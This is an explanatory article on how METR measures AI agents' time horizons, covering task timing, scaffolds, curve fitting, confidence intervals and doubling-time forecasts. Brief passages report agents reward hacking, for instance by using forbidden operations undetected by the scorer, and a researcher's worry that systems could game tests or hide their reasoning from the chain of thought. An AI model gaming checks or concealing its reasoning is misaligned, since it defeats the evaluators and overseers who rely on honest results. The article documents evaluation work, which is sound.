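# How independent evaluators measure the length of task AI agents can complete, and what the results did to AI forecasts

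## What is a time horizon, and who measures it?

A time horizon measures how much an AI system can do on its own. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the system is expected to succeed at a stated rate. The rate is 50% unless another is given. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published values for new models since. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has circulated well beyond the research world. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox argues that officials who have time to follow only one indicator of AI progress should probably follow this one.

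*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists a task named munge_data. It asks for a Python program that converts data from one format to another, and whoever attempts it has to infer the conversion rules from example files. The task's length is 56 minutes. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. The time they take is called the task's human baseline. For the rest, METR relies on estimates.

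The AI then attempts the same task several times, and a program checks each result. If an AI has a time horizon of 56 minutes, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks the length of munge_data. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures across a large set of tasks. The short tasks in the 2025 set include identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands for the computer), which takes a person three seconds. The long ones include rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor, which takes a person eight hours.

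A language model by itself only produces text, but munge_data requires opening files, running code and reacting to errors. METR therefore tests agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the scaffold. It shows the model its instructions and the state of the computer, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and shows the result. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. A time horizon therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold matters less for a model too weak to use it. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fails completely in such a loop, so METR had to test it by a simpler method.

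The scaffold reaches a commercial model through the developer's API (application programming interface), a paid connection that other customers also use. API access lets METR use the model but not see any of the developer's internal data or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour.

### METR and its purpose

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research and is pronounced "meter". It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took its present name as an independent nonprofit. On 16 December, more than a year before the time horizon existed, it advertised a bounty for difficult, varied tasks for testing autonomous agents.

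In the same months, the group was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers later adopted such policies. The policies depend on accurate tests to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the group had a practical reason to want better tests.

The larger reason is that METR, by its own description, studies advanced agents to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It fears a future in which systems far more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The connection between that worry and timing programmers is not obvious, and Filan asked about it in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper.

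Rein's answer started from the inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, money and skilled labour. If AI systems could supply most of the labour, each generation would help to build the next, and progress might become very fast. One company could then pull far ahead of the others, concentrating power in its hands. The developer's grounds for believing its system safe might also fail. A system could understand the tests well enough to game them, or keep its real reasoning out of its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts), and staff in a hurry might not notice. Rein did not treat the acceleration as certain, since computing power and data might hold progress back even if AI supplied plenty of labour. METR wanted to know how close the world was to finding out whether the acceleration would happen.

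For that reason, most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. AI research consists largely of such work, and some of the dangers directly involve it. The choice was also practical, since a program can check whether code works, whereas nobody has an easy and reliable automatic check for good fiction. AI companies also concentrate their training on these fields, and Rein agreed it was fair to object that a measure confined to them will overstate the models' abilities.

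His rule of thumb was to start worrying at a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a week of work, because a company might then hand weeks of research to its agents. Apart from that rough guide, he said, METR did not really know what time horizon should cause worry.

METR's finances bear on how far to trust its results. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million. It does accept access to models from AI companies, along with large quantities of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use of their models. These tokens are worth a good deal to METR because it runs about a thousand attempts for each model it evaluates. METR therefore needs the goodwill of the companies it measures, which is an obvious weakness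 in an evaluator.

### The trouble with ordinary benchmarks

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which a model gets a percentage score. Rein told Filan that models usually do badly on a new benchmark at first, and developers then improve them until scores reach 100%, or a slightly lower ceiling caused by errors in the test. The benchmark is then saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. This tends to happen quickly, partly because of the tasks developers choose. In a list of the measure's limitations by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, METR (2026) acknowledged that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might within one or two years.

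Saturation is a bigger problem because researchers cannot combine the scores of successive benchmarks into one continuous measure. A score of 90% on an easy test from 2017 and one of 30% on a hard test from 2025 have no common unit, so the drop between them doesn't show whether AI improved. Some benchmark builders also try out questions on the best models of the day and keep the ones those models get wrong, so early scores are low partly because of how the questions were chosen. Kwa and colleagues cite GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, as two models that existing benchmarks could not meaningfully compare.

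Human time supplies the missing unit, since it can measure both a three-second question and an eight-hour project. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had already proposed describing AI systems by the time people need for the same work, and METR credits him. METR added the expensive part, a wide range of tasks with measured human times.

The unit also helped explain a gap that METR described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, its plain-language announcement of March 2025. The models of the day beat experts at most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's explanation was that agents fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step. Its results fitted this explanation, with models succeeding almost every time at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time at tasks that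 took more than about four hours.

Filan raised a fair objection to measuring difficulty by time. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for someone who knows how. Most people would say the equation is harder, but the two tasks get the same rating. Rein replied that this was roughly the intention. Plenty of benchmarks already rank problems by how few people can solve them, and models had reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad while still struggling with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted to set expertise aside and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, a notion Rein himself called "mushy". A long time horizon is therefore much stronger evidence of persistence across many steps than of brilliance.

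Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but any given set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

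### Common misreadings

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recounts how technology enthusiasts took the chart as proof that machines with general human abilities were close, while people worried about AI safety took it as a sign of catastrophe. The chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. METR has tried to correct misreadings, mostly in the questions and answers that accompany *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new values.

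The hours in a time horizon are the hours a human would need to do the task. The most common mistake is to read them as the time an agent can run unattended. An agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person, because it often writes the code in one go and has less to look up. Leaving an agent running all weekend would not make its time horizon 48 hours. Many small jobs don't add up to a long one either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its model of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

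A two-hour time horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in METR's set, not to every job that takes two hours. Time horizons in other fields are very different. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes, when the leading models could do hours of software work.

Even within software, the 50% figure is an average over tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On most two-hour tasks, then, the model will succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time, rather than succeed about half the time, though someone with a particular task may not know which to expect.

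A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. The people who set METR's baselines are professionals with about five years of experience on average, most of them graduates of highly ranked universities. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the background knowledge of regular team members. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take a maintainer roughly half an hour to an hour and a half.

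Finally, an agent is expected to fail half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, and it cannot be trusted with every shorter task either. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, was four to six times shorter than the main figure in the 2025 paper. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, which METR's tasks largely leave out.

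### Levels of access

METR does not present its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every model and can test only what developers give it access to. Public API access lets it evaluate a released model through the interface paying customers use. Early access lets it evaluate a model before release by agreement with the developer, as it did in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Deep access includes a developer's staff, internal measurements and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises one example, METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which it reported on in November 2026.

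## How is a time horizon calculated?

Most of the method for calculating a time horizon comes from the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, though METR has since changed the tasks and some details.

### The tasks

The first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. Each task consists of written instructions, any files the agent needs and a program that scores the result. METR wanted realistic work that someone with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks, and it checked that at least one person had completed each task from the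 instructions given.

RE-Bench supplied seven harder tasks in machine-learning research, each eight hours long. In one, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and has to make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. A task like this has no natural end because a faster version may always exist, so METR has to time it differently from the others.

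The other 66 tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps that take people one to 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files, including one called credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. Others are to complete a single word of code, do simple arithmetic or decide which team at a company should look into an alert.

METR wrote SWAA to measure old models. METR's early work used only HCAST and RE-Bench and models from 2023 and 2024, which was too short a period to extrapolate from. GPT-3 scored zero on both collections, so extending the trend back to 2019 required tasks that take a few seconds. To avoid favouring particular models, METR drafted 71 SWAA tasks without seeing how any model did on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. Most SWAA tasks take less than 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so time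 horizons between those lengths are harder to measure.

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, according to METR (2026). METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily pass by exploiting the test without doing the work (reward hacking). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR keeps about 85% of the set private to reduce the chance that developers train their models on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, some of them more open-ended.

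### Timing people

For HCAST, METR tries to give contractors tasks that suit their experience. It records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. Contractors earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, across the three collections.

These times include more than the work itself. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic). Agents also have to read the instructions, but they rarely need to look up that kind of thing.

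METR uses only the successful human attempts, which for HCAST left 286 of about 460. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption, and the pay scheme made this worse. A contractor who doubted they could finish a task could expect to earn more by making a quick guess and moving on. METR could instead have estimated how the chance of success rises with the time people spend, but that would have required far more attempts at each task than it could collect. Dropping failures may make the recorded length of a hard task too short, because the people who finish it may be unusually fast.

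METR then combines the times from successful attempts at a task using their geometric mean. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people finish a task in 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the ordinary average is 110 minutes, because the slowest time pulls it well above the other two. The geometric mean is about 76 minutes. It suits these data because people's times differ by multiples, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did.

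RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length. METR gave expert contractors eight hours, told them to get the best score they could, and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. To pass, an agent has to match what a typical expert achieves in a working day. The contractors were allowed AI tools, so the pass mark may be somewhat higher than it would be without them.

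METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web application that stops the clock as soon as the person chooses an answer. The usual setup adds anywhere from a few seconds to tens of seconds to the measured time, which is longer than a two-second task itself. Each task's length is based on the times of three or four people.

Some tasks have no reliable human time because nobody has completed them under proper conditions. A METR researcher estimates the length of these tasks, sometimes with an outside expert's help. The evidence can include similar tasks that people have completed, or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. TH1 had 21 such estimates, all in HCAST. Estimates matter more in TH1.1, because METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest tasks have the most influence on the time horizons of the strongest models,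 so those horizons depend heavily on researchers' judgement.

### Running the agent

METR begins an evaluation by getting the model to work properly. For an unreleased model, it has to set up access controls and deal with any unfamiliar behaviour in the API. For a model with public weights, it looks for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because most of the tasks are private, keeps no copy of the data.

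METR then tunes the agent on a small set of development tasks. It chooses a scaffold, either one of its own or a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The development tasks are separate from the test tasks because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could happen to suit them and overstate the model's ability on other tasks.

For most models in the 2025 paper, the scaffold just ran the model's commands one at a time. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, did badly with that scaffold, so METR gave it a more elaborate one called Triframe. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, three possible commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It then scored all six commands twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average score. METR engineers spent two to three weeks on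 o1's setup and about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The other models got at most minor changes, and Kwa and colleagues accept that some could have done better with more work on their setups.

After tuning, METR runs the agent on the full test set. It ran each task about eight times for the 2025 paper and now runs each one six times, starting afresh each time. A language model can take different routes through the same problem, so METR needs several attempts to see how often it succeeds.

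The limit on tokens in each run could easily distort the result, because an agent that runs out fails the task even if it was on course to succeed. METR therefore checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. In the 2025 paper, success rates for most of the models had levelled off well before the limit. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR estimated a person would be paid for the same task, based on a Google engineer's salary of about $144 an hour.

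METR also has to catch reward hacking. One RE-Bench task asks for a text-prediction model built without certain standard operations, including division. Agents sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, which the scoring program could not detect. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for suspicious behaviour in the records of the runs. Several reviewers then examine each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart some because of breakdowns and faulty tasks, and the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

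Every run is scored as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a score on a scale, the agent passes if it reaches the same target as the human contractors. Counting partial scores would make a large difference to some models. Kwa and colleagues found that it would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon in TH1 from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They preferred pass or fail because an agent can average half marks on a task without ever matching a person's result.

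For TH1.1, METR also switched the software that runs its agents from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR compared the two on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6 minutes on Inspect. The difference nearly disappeared on the new task set, so the switch explains little of the change between TH1 and TH1.1.

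### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and the agent's success rate on it. It assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(b), whether the task goes from two minutes to one or from eight hours to four.

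The paper writes the slope as β and does not give the base of its logarithms. A later post on the statistical model, METR (2026), gives a formula for the 80% time horizon that is correct only for natural logarithms. METR's β is therefore b divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times b. Both versions give the same curve, but base 2 has the advantage that b describes the effect of one doubling.

METR finds h and b by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that would make the observed results most probable. If S is the share of runs that succeeded at a task, the task contributes

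w × (S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P))

to a total, and METR looks for the h and b that make the total as large as possible. The weight w is there because some tasks closely resemble each other. One family in the set consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that is good at one is likely to be good at the rest. A task from a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. In a family of nine, each task counts for a third, so the family counts for as much as three unrelated tasks. METR reports that leaving the weights out would change time horizons by less than 10%.

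The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. They usually estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans, and estimates only the agent's ability. As a result, ability is measured in minutes or hours, and a model's time horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested. The method also assumes that two tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for a model, which is often untrue.

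An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. For an agent with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6, dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings below 120 minutes, which is 120 / 2²·³, or about 24 minutes. With b = 0.4, the same calculation gives 3.5 doublings and an 80% time horizon of about 11 minutes. The table compares the success rates that the formula predicts for two agents with the same two-hour time horizon.

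| Human time for the task | Success with b = 0.6 | Success with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 31% |

The agent with the shallower slope does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Which agent is more useful depends on whether the user can tolerate failures.

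The formula also gives a time horizon for any other success rate. For the agent with b = 0.6, the 99% time horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result a lot.

One can also calculate the slope from a published pair of time horizons. METR's first values for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings. Dividing ln 4 by 3.4 gives a slope of about 0.4.

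GPT-5 had a steeper curve than Opus 4.5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread of forum comments, reports METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.56. Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon at 50%, but only two more minutes at 80%. By these figures, someone who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five would have gained almost nothing from the newer model.

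The two curves cross at about 20 minutes. For shorter tasks, Opus 4.5 has a higher predicted failure rate than GPT-5 (3.5% against 1.8% on a one-minute task). This is probably a result of METR using only two numbers to fit each curve to tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, rather than a sign that the newer model was worse at one-minute tasks. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the fit's penalty as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%, so a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve.

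An error caused part of the shallowness. Until March 2026, METR's code used regularization, a common statistical technique, to penalise steep slopes, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. The published pair for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so 0.4 is probably a little low.

The time horizon is calculated from the whole curve, not from any single task. In the 2025 paper, for example, o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes even though it succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI republishes the values, incorrectly introduces the measure as "based on the longest task that the model can complete", but its more detailed account further down is correct.

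### Confidence intervals

METR would have got a somewhat different time horizon with a different set of tasks. It estimates how different by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own data to imitate repeating the experiment. It draws task families at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from within those families and runs from within those tasks, and fits the curve again. METR repeated this 10,000 times for its 2025 paper. The 95% confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons.

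METR draws task families first because similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Drawing tasks one by one would treat nine crosswords as nine independent pieces of evidence, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

The intervals are wide, especially for the best models. The first one for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours, around an estimate of just under five hours. The upper end was so high because the agent succeeded at many of the longest tasks, leaving few failures to show the limit of its ability. The long tasks added in TH1.1 narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours, around a new estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. But the next models did well on the new tasks too, and the intervals widened again. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and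 points out that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't.

These intervals account for random variation in METR's sample of tasks and between runs, but not for errors in the human times or the possibility that a different curve would fit better.

### The doubling time

To get the trend, METR plots the time horizon of each frontier model against the date on which its developer announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR fits the line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line has the form

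log₂ h = a + d/T

where d is the release date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted it to 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

Comparing the first and last models gives a rough check on this. GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or 11.7 doublings. They were released a little over six years apart, so each doubling took roughly 190 days on average. The fitted figure is longer because o3 was above the line that best fits all 12 models.

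METR had to approximate the oldest data points. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models, which OpenAI described as equivalent, and plotted them at the original models' release dates. GPT-2 could attempt only the SWAA tasks. METR reasonably gave it zero on all other tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero on them.

The interval for the doubling time is proportionally much narrower than the intervals for individual models' time horizons, because the errors in those estimates are largely correlated. If METR's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, for example, every model's estimated time horizon will be too long, which raises the trend line without making it much steeper.

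An error in the slope of the trend line matters much more for forecasts than an error in its height. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which o1 has a time horizon of 39 minutes and the doubling time is 218 days. AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's real time horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would add 4.8 years.

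When METR moved to TH1.1, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because the new scaffold would have needed significant changes to work with them. Its long-run trend therefore combines their TH1 values with TH1.1 values for later models. The doubling time for this trend is 196 days, the same as METR got from the old task set over the same period. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 use only models that METR tested on the new tasks, and they are steeper.

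## What trend do the measurements show?

The time horizon of the best AI agents has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. A trend line that starts in 2023 gives a doubling time of just over four months, and one that starts in 2024 gives three months. In May 2026, the best model's time horizon exceeded what METR's tasks could reliably measure, so the newest part of the trend is the least certain.

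### From an hour to five hours in 2025

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with a time horizon of just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth since 2024 might have been faster than the seven-month doubling trend, but they had little more than a year of data to test this.

METR kept adding models to the chart, and five of them set records on TH1 before the end of the year: o3 in April, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and Claude Opus 4.5 in December. Opus 4.5's time horizon was five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. That is a doubling about every 115 days, well under seven months.

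Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

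The 80% time horizon rose much less in the same months. According to tdo, the best value before GPT-5 was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% time horizon tripled while the 80% time horizon rose by about a third. METR's curve fitting may explain part of that difference, but anyone who followed only the 80% figure through 2025 would have seen little sign of a speed-up.

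### The new task set of January 2026

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it moved to TH1.1. It left out the three oldest, models that their developers no longer offered, and models that had been far behind the frontier at release, which were unlikely to affect the trend.

The table gives the main values on each task set, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Most come from the comparison that METR published with TH1.1. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A dash means the source has no value for that model on that task set.

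| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
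| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44–144) | 101 min (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 min (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | on METR's chart from May 2026 | – | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

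Values from different columns are not comparable. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55% when METR changed the tasks, though the model was the same. Values within a column also have small inconsistencies. For example, the 2025 paper gives o3 a time horizon of 110 minutes on TH1, while the January comparison gives 94. The TH1.1 values up to Opus 4.5 also predate METR's March 2026 correction, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is approximate.

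Nearly all the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the changes made the trend line steeper. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for every model from 2025 rose. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1 and 91 times on TH1.1.

The next table shows what this did to the doubling time. The last column converts the TH1.1 figure into growth per year.

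| Models in the trend line | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with TH1 values for the three oldest models | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR describes the change in the middle row as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is how much the doubling time shrank. The number of doublings per year rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

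METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so changing the set slightly changes what it measures. METR considers TH1.1 the better set and accepts the shift as a consequence of improving it. It also notes that the new doubling time from 2023 is inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but concedes that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks. About two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1, though METR had revised some of them, and the result still moved by a fifth.

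### Why the start date matters so much

All three TH1.1 doubling times come from much the same data, but the fastest implies nearly five times as much growth per year as the slowest because growth was uneven. Lee puts GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds and GPT-4 at about four minutes, a jump of three doublings. Then the time horizon hardly moved. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored five minutes on TH1.1, compared with three and a half for GPT-4. Over the next 18 months, the frontier rose from five minutes to 320, or six doublings.

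A trend line fitted from 2019 onward averages over the jump, the flat stretch and the climb. A line from 2023 starts just after the jump and includes the flat stretch, and a line from 2024 covers mostly the climb. If progress normally alternates between climbs and flat stretches, the 89-day figure overstates the rate to expect over several years. If developers found a lasting way to improve their models faster in 2024, earlier years are a poor guide to future progress. We can't tell from the doubling times alone which is true.

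A short window is also more sensitive to measurement errors for individual models. The doubling time calculated from only the first and last models, GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, is 93 days. It would be 110 days if Opus 4.5's real time horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval, and 78 days if it were at the top. The same calculation from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which has to combine a TH1 value with a TH1.1 value, gives 187 days, with a range of 172 to 201. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5 therefore changes the short-window estimate by about 17% in either direction and the long-window estimate by about 8%.

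The choice of doubling time greatly changes the forecast. Opus 4.5 was five doublings short of a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). If the time horizon doubles every 196 days after the model's release in November 2025, it will reach one month in the summer of 2028. With a doubling time of 131 days, it will do so in September 2027, and with 89 days, in February 2027.

### The tasks run out

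METR knew when it released TH1.1 that the task set would soon be too easy. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated already and said METR needed longer tasks. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, and by April its estimate for the model was 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before Claude Opus 4.6.

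Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. After this result, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, ten months before they were due. Other METR staff urged caution about the number itself. Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

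The measurements were too noisy to show whether growth had sped up again. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. From that starting point, a doubling time of 196 days would predict a time horizon of about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, 131 days would predict 8 hours, and 89 days would predict 9. All three predictions are below Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours but inside its interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded, correctly on these figures, that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

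On 8 May, METR added an estimate of "at least" 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, along with the warning about values above 16 hours. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

A rough calculation shows why so few long tasks can't give a precise time horizon. For an agent whose success rate falls with a slope of 0.5, which is typical of recent models, the formula predicts success on 50% of 16-hour tasks if the agent's time horizon is 16 hours, and 62% if it is 32 hours. Over five tasks, that is a difference of about half a success. On eight-hour tasks the predictions are 62% and 73%, so even if all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more were exactly eight hours long, the difference would be between three and four successes. A couple of faulty tasks, or a few wrong guesses about how long people would take, could shift the estimate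 from 16 hours to 32 or back.

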